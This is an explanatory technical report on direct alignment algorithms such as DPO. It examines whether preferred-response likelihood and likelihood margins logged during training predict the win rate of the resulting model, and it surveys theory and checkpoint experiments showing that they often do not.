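# Do preferred-response likelihood and likelihood margins predict model quality in direct alignment training?

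## How direct alignment training works and what its logs record

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards responses with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do without the separate reward model, and its method, DPO, is the best-known direct alignment algorithm. The term "direct alignment algorithms" comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), which described DPO and two closely related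 methods with one formula.

During direct alignment training, the log updates every few steps and includes two quantities that look like measures of progress. One is the probability the model assigns to the better response, and the other is the margin by which that probability exceeds the worse response's. It would be convenient if either predicted the quality of what the model then writes. The training software gets both with almost no extra computation while calculating the loss, whereas judging the model's writing means generating hundreds of responses and having people or another model compare them. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found, to their surprise, that neither quantity reliably predicts quality.

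### Preference pairs and the reference model

The better-rated response in a pair is called the preferred (or chosen) response, and the other is the dispreferred (or rejected) one. A typical dataset pairs two summaries of the same Reddit post, or two replies to the same request for advice. Most datasets record only which response raters preferred. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority use a single rater or release only the aggregate verdict, so a pair that would split people 55 to 45 looks the same as one everybody would agree on.

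Before preference training, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning, in which they show the model good responses and raise the probability it gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). They then freeze a copy, called the reference model, and measure every later change against it. For DPO experiments that had no suitable fine-tuned model, such as those on dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. In those experiments, fine-tuning had already raised the probability of the preferred responses before DPO began.

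### From a reward to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a chance of one half. A lead of 2.3 gives about 0.91.

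In RLHF, developers fit r to the preference data and then look for the model π that makes the following as large as possible:

(average of r(x, y) over the model's own responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution has moved from that of the reference model, π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Without the penalty, the model could drift to odd text on which the learned scores are meaningless.

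This problem has an exact solution on paper. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score, and rescales:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the equation round and express the score through the model:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

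Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other, the awkward term cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can report. Writing y_w for the preferred and y_l for the dispreferred response, Rafailov and colleagues fit the model by maximum likelihood, which gives the DPO loss for one pair:

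L = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

Each of the two terms inside σ is the implicit reward of one response, and their difference is the margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin estimates how much better the preferred response is, and σ(margin) is the predicted probability that a rater would choose it.

### DPO, IPO and the hinge loss

Other direct alignment algorithms keep the margin and change the function applied to it. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, line them up as convex functions of the same quantity, all of them smooth or piecewise stand-ins for a plain count of wrongly ordered pairs. With m for the margin:

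| Loss | Formula | Value at m = 0 | Value at m = 2.3 | Where it is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.693 | 0.0955 | nowhere finite: it falls for ever |
| IPO | (m − ½)² | 0.25 | 3.24 | at m = ½ |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | at every m of 1 or more |

Under DPO, a bigger margin always means a lower loss, though with diminishing returns. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one response always wins, the optimal model gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β, because Bradley-Terry can represent certainty only as an infinite difference in scores. Real preferences are seldom that certain, but they can look certain when the dataset holds only a few votes on a pair of responses. Even if 80 per cent of people would prefer one response, those few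 votes may well be unanimous.

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as the remedy. Its squared loss has a target, and a margin beyond the target costs as much as one equally far short of it. In their notation, with τ in the place of β, the difference between the two log-ratios should come to 1/(2τ), which is 5 when τ is 0.1. Their simplest illustration has two possible responses, a reference model that gives each a probability of one half, and a first response that always wins. With τ = 1 the best IPO model gives the winner a probability of about 0.62. The best DPO model gives it 1. (Some papers, including that of Tang and colleagues, write the IPO loss as (m − 1)². That is the same loss with the coefficient doubled, but it means that IPO margins from two codebases may not be comparable.)

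The hinge loss has a threshold where IPO has a target: once the margin passes it, the pair stops contributing to the training. It comes from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, and their original version had no reference model in it. It compared plain log-likelihoods, and it added a separate term that kept a good response probable so that the model would stay near its starting point:

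max( 0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x) ) − λ log π(y_ref|x).

Here δ is the required lead, y_ref is the response to keep probable, and λ is the weight on keeping it probable. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, then divided each probability by the reference model's, which gives the form in the table. Their coefficient, equivalent to β here, was 0.05, so a pair stopped contributing to the loss only when the difference between the log-ratios reached 20. Both versions are called "hinge". Shi and colleagues used the version without a reference model in the main term, while TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, offers the version with one.

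### What the log contains

The *DPO Trainer* page in the documentation for TRL, a Hugging Face library, lists the quantities that TRL records. The DPO guide from Thinking Machines, an AI company, lists much the same quantities as key metrics: the loss, the accuracy, the margin and the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

The preferred likelihood is the log-probability that the model gives the preferred response. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens that gets more negative as the response gets longer. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a per-token average. The sum and the average can lead to different conclusions about responses of unequal length, and published work mixes them. Shi and colleagues trained their DPO and IPO models on sums but reported per-token averages. Hugging Face describes its log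 entry as the average log-probability of "the tokens in the chosen completion", which could mean either measure. Readers can usually tell which one was reported from the size of the value, since −1.5 is very unlikely to be the sum for a long answer and −300 is very unlikely to be a per-token average.

The implicit reward for a response is β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for that response to the reference model's. When training starts from the reference model, this reward starts at zero, so a negative reward for the preferred response means that the response has become less likely than it was before training.

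The margin is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the dispreferred one's. This report uses "raw gap" for the difference between their plain log-likelihoods, which involves no reference model or β. The margin equals β times the change in the raw gap from its value under the reference model. Papers often call both quantities "margin". Scaling can also be inconsistent within a single log. In Thinking Machines' sample output, the two rewards differ by 0.0215 but the logged margin is 0.0021, a tenth as much, which looks as if a β of 0.1 was applied twice.

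Two accuracy metrics record only whether these differences are positive. Reward accuracy, which TRL logs, is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. The two can differ when the reference model ranked a pair wrongly. Suppose it gave the preferred response a log-likelihood of −60 and the other −50, and training moves these to −58 and −54. The margin is now positive, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy, but the model still gives the preferred response the lower probability. Chen and colleagues think ranking accuracy matters more in practice, because people sample text from the model and not from its ratio to a reference model, but they do not offer it as a measure of quality. Length also distorts ranking accuracy. One can rank by per-token averages instead, but nobody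 has a clear way to sample from a length-normalised model.

### Win rate and its judges

Every log entry described so far measures fixed text. The software feeds the model a response that somebody else wrote and records the probabilities the model assigns to it, without having the model generate any text.

Win rate measures how well a model writes its own answers. The model answers a set of prompts, and a judge compares each answer with one from a rival model, the starting model, or the dataset. In the original DPO experiments on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to the human-written one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

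Such figures depend on the judge and how it is prompted. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's on pairs of DPO and PPO summaries. When they asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, DPO won 47 per cent of comparisons. When they also asked which was more concise, it won 54 per cent. With human raters, it won 58 per cent. They attribute the difference between prompts to GPT-4's tendency to choose longer, more repetitive summaries than people do. Still, with the second prompt, GPT-4 agreed with individual humans 67 per cent of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 65 per cent of the time.

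Other groups use other judges. Zhao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter ranking model that matched held-out human choices about 73 per cent of the time. Judged by this model, the best version of their 770-million-parameter model beat the human-written summaries in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 45 per cent for the same model before preference training. Human evaluators broadly confirmed the ordering, choosing the SLiC-HF summary from a set of four 73 per cent of the time. Instead of counting wins, Shi and colleagues report a "win probability", which is σ of the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers, averaged over 433 prompts. Chen and colleagues call human win rates the gold standard, but note that they are expensive and vary with the pool of workers, and that model judges have biases of their own. Win rate is therefore a noisy but relevant measure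 of quality.

### A worked example

In an example with one preference pair and β = 0.1, the model is identical to the reference model before training, so the margin is zero and the DPO loss is log 2, or 0.693. Its summed log-likelihood is −40 for the preferred response and −42 for the dispreferred response. After some training, these log-likelihoods are −55 and −80.

| | Before | After | Implicit reward after |
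|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −40 | −55 | 0.1 × (−15) = −1.5 |
| Dispreferred response | −42 | −80 | 0.1 × (−38) = −3.8 |
| Raw gap | 2 | 25 | |
| Margin | 0 | 2.3 | |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.0955 | |

The preferred response has lost 15 units of log-likelihood, so the model is now about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times less likely to produce it. Most of the log still looks good. The dispreferred response has fallen further, so the margin is healthy and the loss is down by 86 per cent. The pair also counts as correct for both kinds of accuracy. Researchers call this pattern likelihood displacement.

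The loss would have been the same if the preferred response had risen to −35 and the other had dropped to −60, because that also widens the raw gap by 23. The preferred response's own implicit reward, which is also logged, differs between the two cases. It is −1.5 in the first and +0.5 in the second. The fall looks smaller as a per-token average, which goes from −2 to −2.75 if the preferred response has 20 tokens.

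This alone does not show that the model has got worse. At a log-likelihood of −40, the exact wording had only about four chances in a billion billion of appearing to begin with. The effect on a user depends on which other responses gained the probability that this one lost, and the example does not include that information.

### Why a high likelihood and a wide margin looked like good signs

For the preferred likelihood, the expectation came partly from the DPO paper itself. Training lowers the loss by stepping against its gradient, and for one pair that step points along

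β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ],

and Rafailov and colleagues annotated the terms in the bracket "increase likelihood" of the preferred response and "decrease likelihood" of the dispreferred one. The factor in front gives more weight to pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. Read this way, DPO resembles supervised fine-tuning with an added push away from bad examples, and supervised fine-tuning works precisely by making good responses more probable. A fall in the preferred likelihood then looks like a fault in the training.

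The case for the margin is more theoretical. If σ(m) is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the better response, then a model with wide margins has apparently learned what raters like. Tang and colleagues also prove, for the whole family of losses, that the model that minimises the loss is the one RLHF would ideally reach with the corresponding reward. This theorem applies only to the exact minimum, which trained models don't reach in practice. So although DPO's loss falls as the margin grows, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a wider margin brings a model closer to that ideal.

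Chen and colleagues describe it as conventional wisdom that preference training teaches a model to give better text a higher likelihood, and they note that several algorithms were designed to do this. Hugging Face now gives users a more cautious account, saying that DPO typically widens the margin by making dispreferred responses less likely rather than preferred ones more likely. There were also early signs that training scores might not track quality. Zhao and colleagues, training directly on human-labelled pairs, found that their loss fell as expected while the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off, and they used their ranking model to choose a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). Rafailov and colleagues noticed that their dialogue model's win rate declined slightly as training continued. At the end of the DPO paper, they asked whether this was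 over-optimisation, in which the measure being optimised keeps improving after real quality has stopped improving.

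## Why the training objective does not determine what a model says

Researchers usually attribute over-optimisation in RLHF to a reward model that gives high scores to bad text. DPO has no such model, so if its loss improves while the writing gets worse, there must be another explanation. Several groups have looked for one in the loss function itself. Each of their mathematical arguments holds only under its own assumptions, some of which are much less realistic than others.

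### Different models with the same loss

The DPO loss for a pair of responses depends on their probabilities only through the ratio between them, so halving both leaves the loss unchanged. The lost probability must go to other responses, because the total is always one, but the loss does not depend on which ones receive it.

Rafailov and colleagues formalize this observation as a proposition in their scaling-law paper. They write each training pair as a list of numbers with one entry for every possible response to every prompt. The entry is +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the dispreferred one and 0 everywhere else. Stacking these lists gives a matrix Q with one row per pair and one column per possible response. Q has far more columns than rows, so it has a null space, meaning a set of directions in which the model's log-probabilities can change without changing any margin.

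The proposition gives two conditions under which infinitely many minima of the loss put probability on responses outside the dataset. First, some direction in the null space must involve only responses in the dataset. Second, every prompt must have at least one possible response outside the dataset, which is true of practically any language dataset. The proof starts at one minimum, moves along such a direction so that a response in the dataset loses probability, and then adjusts the probabilities of unseen responses so that the probabilities sum to one again.

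Their example has one prompt, three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons: y₁ beats y₂, and y₂ beats y₁. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss reaches its minimum of log 2 per comparison whenever the trained model does too. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) therefore both minimise the loss. So does (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), which almost always writes y₃, the response that nobody rated. The limit of such policies is (0, 0, 1), which always writes y₃, although the ratio of the first two probabilities is undefined there because both are zero.

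The example depends on the two comparisons conflicting. Rafailov and colleagues use this conflict to meet the null-space condition, which they consider the harder of the two conditions. The conflict also keeps the best margin finite, whereas unanimous comparisons would make it infinite. But most preference datasets contain only one judgment per pair, so direct contradictions should be uncommon, and the example is weak evidence about ordinary training.

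Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, reach a similar result without any conflict. They assume that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the model has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. The loss then approaches its lowest value whenever the dispreferred responses' probability goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability above zero, however small. A model could therefore put nearly all its probability on text that does not appear in the dataset and still be a global minimiser. A larger β only slows the approach to this end point.

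Fisch and colleagues think their set-up is more realistic than it looks, since real models have billions of parameters and real datasets have one or a few annotations per comparison. This is only partly convincing, because responses in a real model share parameters, so raising the probability of one good answer tends to raise that of its paraphrases, and because nobody trains until the loss reaches its limit. However, Rafailov and colleagues ran a toy experiment with shared parameters. They trained a small recurrent network to choose among three actions at each step of a tree, first by fine-tuning it on one preferred path and then by preference training on a single pair of paths. With DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, some paths outside the data gained substantial probability, and both paths in the pair lost probability.

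Reinforcement learning on the same preferences has a safeguard that DPO lacks. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three responses, one comparison and a reference model that never produces the third response. PPO's KL penalty rules out the third response, but a model can minimise the DPO loss while favouring it. More generally, the paper shows that every PPO solution minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO also has solutions PPO cannot reach.

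Better coverage would remove the ambiguity. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO optimum is unique when the sampling of pairs and the reference model both give every response a positive probability. The comparisons then fix the ratios between all the responses' probabilities, and only one set of probabilities with those ratios adds up to one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that, if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the minimiser keeps a positive probability on every response in the data that the reference model could write. Each such response has some chance of winning a comparison, and a winner with zero probability would make the loss infinite. These results don't contradict Fisch and colleagues, whose pairs have a single vote each. They also offer little reassurance in practice, because a real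 dataset has perhaps two of the astronomical number of possible responses to each prompt, and a positive probability may still be one in a trillion.

### What one training step does to a pair

A loss with many minima might still be harmless if training reliably reached the good ones. Checking whether it does requires following the gradient.

Let g_w be the gradient of log π(y_w|x), that is, the list of rates at which this log-probability changes as each parameter changes, and let g_l be the same for the dispreferred response. As the DPO gradient shows, a step on the pair changes the parameters by C(g_w − g_l), where C is always positive and includes the step size. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters:

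Δ log π(y_w|x) ≈ C( ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l )

Δ log π(y_l|x) ≈ C( g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² )

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g_w − g_l‖², which cannot be negative, so to this approximation a step never narrows the margin. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever the inner product g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this dependence of each response's likelihood on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement".

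Suppose C is 1, the squared norms are 1 for the preferred response and 4 for the dispreferred one, and the inner product is 1.5. The preferred log-likelihood then changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the dispreferred one by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, so the raw gap grows by 2 and the margin by 2β. The middle row of the table shows this case, and the rows above and below it show two variations.

| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w·g_l | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Change in raw gap |
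|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 | +4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2 |

The gap grows by the same amount in the last two rows, although the likelihoods of both responses fall in one and rise in the other. A rise in both is a problem when the dispreferred response is something the model should stop producing, such as dangerous instructions. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries, both likelihoods tended to rise in Mistral 7B and to fall in Llama-3 8B. They often find a larger gradient for the dispreferred response, which favours a fall in both.

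Yuan and colleagues attribute the alignment of the two gradients to wording that the responses share. When each answer is a single token and the model spreads its probability evenly over some set of candidates, they prove that the inner product of the gradients is negative, so the preferred answer becomes more probable and the other less probable, as intended. When longer answers differ by one word in the middle, the words before the difference in the preferred answer keep their probability and the differing word gains probability, but the shared words after it become less probable. The longer this shared ending, the larger the total decrease. The proof assumes that the shared words are at least as probable after the preferred word as after the dispreferred one. A related possible cause is similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses.

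Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the likelihood of the correct answer rose. It fell when the answers also contained the word "sentiment", and fell further when they shared a longer ending. This trend matches the theory, but the formula did not predict either fall, because the inner product stayed below the threshold both times. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation may be too loose. A real update also averages over many pairs, each of which can change the others' likelihoods. Gradient entanglement is therefore a plausible account of how likelihood displacement arises, but the formula does not reliably predict it for a given pair.

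### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains where probability goes when training makes a token less likely. A language model uses the softmax function to turn each token's raw score into a probability. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase.

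A small calculation shows how uneven the result can be. Four tokens start with the probabilities in the second column, and one step of size 1 lowers the probability of either the least likely token or the most likely one.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

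D already had almost no probability, yet pushing it down nearly halves the probabilities of B and C, and A gains what the others lose. If a preferred response needs token C at this point, that response becomes less likely even though the step targeted D. Pushing down A instead raises the probabilities of the other three. Ren and Sutherland call the concentration of probability on the top token the squeezing effect. They expect it to be worst in "off-policy" training, where other models or people wrote the responses, because the model being trained is then likely to assign the dispreferred response a low probability from the start.

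For a single prediction, they prove that the penalised option loses probability and the most likely of the remaining options gains it. The other options tend to lose probability. DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred response, and they write that over whole sequences the effect "can become more complicated".

Their experiments fit the account. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases of both responses in each pair. None of the tracked responses gained probability during DPO. However, the token the model ranked highest at each position of the preferred response did become more likely. The summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability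 of the preferred responses themselves more slowly, from −130 to −90.

The top tokens do not form an answer that the model would write, because each is predicted from the preferred response's preceding words and not the model's own. They do show that the model is putting more probability on whatever it already rated most likely. Ren and Sutherland suspect that this is one source of the repeated phrases that some models produce after preference training. The harm presumably depends on how good the starting model's most likely outputs were. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a later paper on models that process images and text, attributes the problem to unchecked gradients from "easy negatives", which are dispreferred responses that the model already rates very unlikely, and not to preference training itself.

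### A lower loss with a lower win rate

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that improving the DPO objective does not always improve the win rate, so DPO lacks what the paper calls "win rate-correspondence."

The training objective doesn't determine what a model says, partly because the training pairs are fixed. A change to the model can improve its ordering of two responses in the dataset while moving probability to bad responses elsewhere, which lowers both the loss and the win rate. Drawing the pairs from the starting model doesn't solve this, because the model's own distribution changes during training. Zhang and Ranganath show that even if developers drew fresh pairs from the current model at every step, a lower loss still wouldn't guarantee a higher win rate. The DPO loss measures only how closely the model's implied preference probabilities match the raters'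 choices, and that match can improve without the responses getting better.

They also consider a weaker requirement, that a lower loss come with either a higher win rate or a smaller divergence from the reference model. DPO does not meet this requirement either. This does not contradict Tang and colleagues' theorem, which is about the exact minimum. The result also shows only that counterexamples exist. One pair of models in which the model with the lower loss has the lower win rate is enough to break the correspondence, and such a pair need not be typical.

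DPO's derivation assumes that a model can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when a model cannot, DPO training ends at the closest approximation to the raters' true reward that the model can express, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. When that approximation is poor, the mix of pairs can determine which response ranks higher.

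Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2 (best), 1 (middling) and 0 (worst). The model has one adjustable parameter, θ, and its probabilities for the best, middling and worst responses are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where the three responses are equally likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middling and worst responses. Raters usually choose the middling one, and the model can only make it more likely than the worst by raising θ, which makes the best response less likely.

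With β = 10, and ignoring the few other comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest at θ = 0.1. At that point, the probability of the middling response has risen from 0.333 to 0.367 and that of the best has fallen to 0.301, so the model wrongly ranks the middling response above the best. The average true reward of its responses falls from 1 to 0.97 (with β = 1, it would fall to 0.85). Yet both metrics that developers watch improve on the training pairs. The average margin rises from 0 to 0.46, and the average preferred log-likelihood rises by about 0.07.

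The result assumes unlimited comparisons from a Bradley-Terry model and an exact minimum of the loss, so neither scarce data nor a poor optimiser explains this failure. The reference model also covers all three responses. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have moved θ the other way, and so would DPO if most comparisons had been between the best response and the middling one. However, the proof uses very unbalanced numbers of comparisons and a large β, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The model in the proof also has only one parameter, far fewer than a real language model. Gopalan and colleagues reply that even a large model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so some misfit is normal. That seems right, but it doesn't show how large the misfit is.

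### Why a falling preferred likelihood may be normal

*From r to Q* (2024) argues that the preferred likelihood is expected to fall under the usual training recipe, so a fall alone need not worry developers.

Take responses that the reference model itself writes, and average their implicit reward under the trained model:

average over y from π_ref of β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

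KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models are identical. Any change to the model therefore lowers the average log-likelihood of the reference model's own writing. (The divergence here runs in the opposite direction to the penalty in RLHF, which averages over the trained model's responses.)

Suppose a reference model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one the other half. After training, it gives the good answer 90 per cent of the time. The good answer's log-likelihood has risen by 0.59 and the bad one's has fallen by 1.61, so the average log-likelihood of the reference model's answers has dropped by 0.51, even though the model has improved. If training had instead made the model give the bad answer 90 per cent of the time, the average would have dropped by the same amount. The drop therefore measures how far the model has moved from the reference, but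 not whether it has improved.

The average likelihood of the preferred responses must also fall if they resemble samples from the reference model. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses, and the condition holds if the fine-tuning works well enough. If p is the true distribution of preferred responses, the average change in their log-likelihood is exactly KL(p ‖ π_ref) − KL(p ‖ π). Perfect fine-tuning makes the first term zero, so the change cannot be positive. After poor fine-tuning, the average can rise because preference training can still bring the model closer to p.

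Experiments on Reddit summaries in *From r to Q* are consistent with this. When fine-tuning came first, the implicit rewards of both responses fell while the margin grew. Without prior fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend and the reward of the preferred responses stayed above zero. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the direction also depends on the starting point: DPO raises a response's likelihood if the current model underestimates how good it is relative to the alternatives, and lowers it if the model overestimates it.

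Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall in likelihood is necessary for improvement in the standard pipeline, and they compare this fall with measured win rates. But they also warn in *From r to Q* that DPO after the pipeline's initial fine-tuning lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses", which could lead to overfitting.

### An example with three groups of responses

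Model quality then depends on the responses outside the preference pair. To show how much, we can compare three policies. We assign quality 1 to the preferred response, 0 to the dispreferred one, and an average of q to all other possible answers to the prompt.

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | All others | Raw gap | Average quality | At q = 0.9 | At q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 2.30 | 0.20 + 0.78q | 0.902 | 0.278 |
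| Policy 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.60 + 0.20q | 0.780 | 0.620 |
| Policy 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.10 + 0.85q | 0.865 | 0.185 |

Policy 1 makes the preferred response ten times as likely as the dispreferred one, while policy 2 makes it only three times as likely, so policy 1 has the larger raw gap. With the same reference model, policy 1 therefore also has the larger margin and the lower DPO loss for any β. Policy 1 is also the better model if the other responses are nearly as good as the preferred one (q = 0.9), but policy 2 is more than twice as good if they are mostly bad (q = 0.1). The two policies are equally good when q is about 0.69.

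Preferred likelihood and the gap can both be higher for the worse policy. Policy 3 is lower than policy 2 on both measures, but at q = 0.9 it is better because it so rarely gives the bad answer. In a real model, the other responses would vary in quality, and training would change which of them the model is most likely to give, so q would differ from one policy to another.

These arguments show that a good and a bad model can have the same loss and that the margin can grow while the model's writing gets worse, but not how often this happens with ordinary datasets, large models and about one epoch of training. That frequency depends on q, and the only way to find q is to have the model generate text and judge the results.

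## Likelihood, margin and win rate compared across checkpoints

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested many checkpoints for their scaling-law paper, and Shi and colleagues ran a similar comparison a few months later. Each group had its checkpoints answer a fixed set of prompts, scored the answers with a model judge, and compared the scores with the metrics recorded during training. In both sets of experiments, quality tended to rise and then fall as training moved a model further from its starting point. The models that wrote the best answers were not reliably those with the highest preferred-response likelihood or the best results on the preference pairs.

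### The two sets of experiments

| | Command R experiments (Shi) | Pythia experiments (Rafailov) |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 7B and 35B | 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback (62,600 pairs) and a private set of over 100,000 | 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries |
| Losses | DPO, IPO, hinge | DPO, IPO, hinge |
| Settings per loss | six | seven values of β |
| Test prompts | 433 | 256 |
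| Judge | a private reward model | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Opponent | answers from five other models | the summary in the dataset |
| Preferred likelihood | per-token average | summed change from the reference model |

Shi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, started with two models from Cohere's Command R family, both already trained to follow instructions. UltraFeedback is a public collection of chatbot answers rated by an AI model. The private dataset mixes conversations in several languages with code, safety, tool use and database queries. They trained for at most one epoch, which is about 1,950 updates on UltraFeedback, and measured likelihoods on held-out pairs. They measured win rates mainly against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and also against GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Llama 3 chat models. Their judge ranked first at the time on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

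Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned models from Pythia, an open family of research models, on the summarisation data before preference training. They then did 63 training runs, one for each combination of three model sizes, three losses and seven values of β. They judged the final model and four intermediate checkpoints from each run, 315 models in total.

### Preferred likelihood

For each model size, Shi and colleagues plotted win probability against per-token preferred likelihood, with one point for every 500 updates. Win probability peaks at a middling likelihood. A quadratic curve fits the points with a root-mean-square error 24.42 per cent lower than a straight line's for the 7B model and 25.78 per cent lower for the 35B model. Results against the other four opponents looked similar, but this adds little evidence because the same judge scored all five comparisons.

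Preferred likelihood fell during DPO and IPO training, so these runs moved from the high-likelihood end of the hump towards the low end. A model with very high preferred likelihood has therefore often barely changed in training, either because the run has just begun or because its coefficient keeps it close to the starting model. Such a model may score poorly only because it has had little chance to improve. The plot cannot separate this explanation from the possibility that high likelihood is itself harmful.

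Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure. They plotted win rate against the square root of the average fall in the preferred responses' log-likelihood since the start of preference training, again using held-out data. As the likelihood fell, win rate first rose and then declined. They take this as evidence that some fall is necessary for improvement.

Calling a fall in preferred likelihood "necessary" for a better model overstates this evidence. After a model has been fine-tuned on the same kind of summaries, almost any further change lowers the preferred likelihood, so the experiments were unlikely to produce a better model without a fall. They do show that win rate can clearly improve while preferred likelihood falls moderately, so an alert triggered by every fall would also flag good training.

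### Distance from the reference model

Most of the plots in Rafailov and colleagues' paper use KL divergence from the reference model. With d for its square root, they fitted win rates with a formula from an earlier study of over-optimisation in RLHF:

R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that they fitted to the data. The curve climbs while d is small and turns down after log d = a/b − 1. If a were three times b, for instance, the peak would come at d = 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in d did about as well, however, so the data support a hump more clearly than they support this particular equation.

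With small values of β, which hold the model only loosely to the reference, most runs of the 6.9B model did best within the first quarter of the epoch, or roughly the first 180 of 720 updates, then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. At their peak, these runs had not yet seen most of the training pairs, so the decline is not the kind of overfitting in which a model memorises repeated examples.

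The severity of the problem varied with model size and loss function. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did, and it began to deteriorate almost immediately. DPO and the hinge loss behaved alike. IPO kept models closer to the reference, and the 6.9B model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends when they trained Google's Gemma 2 2B with DPO and the hinge loss on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues.

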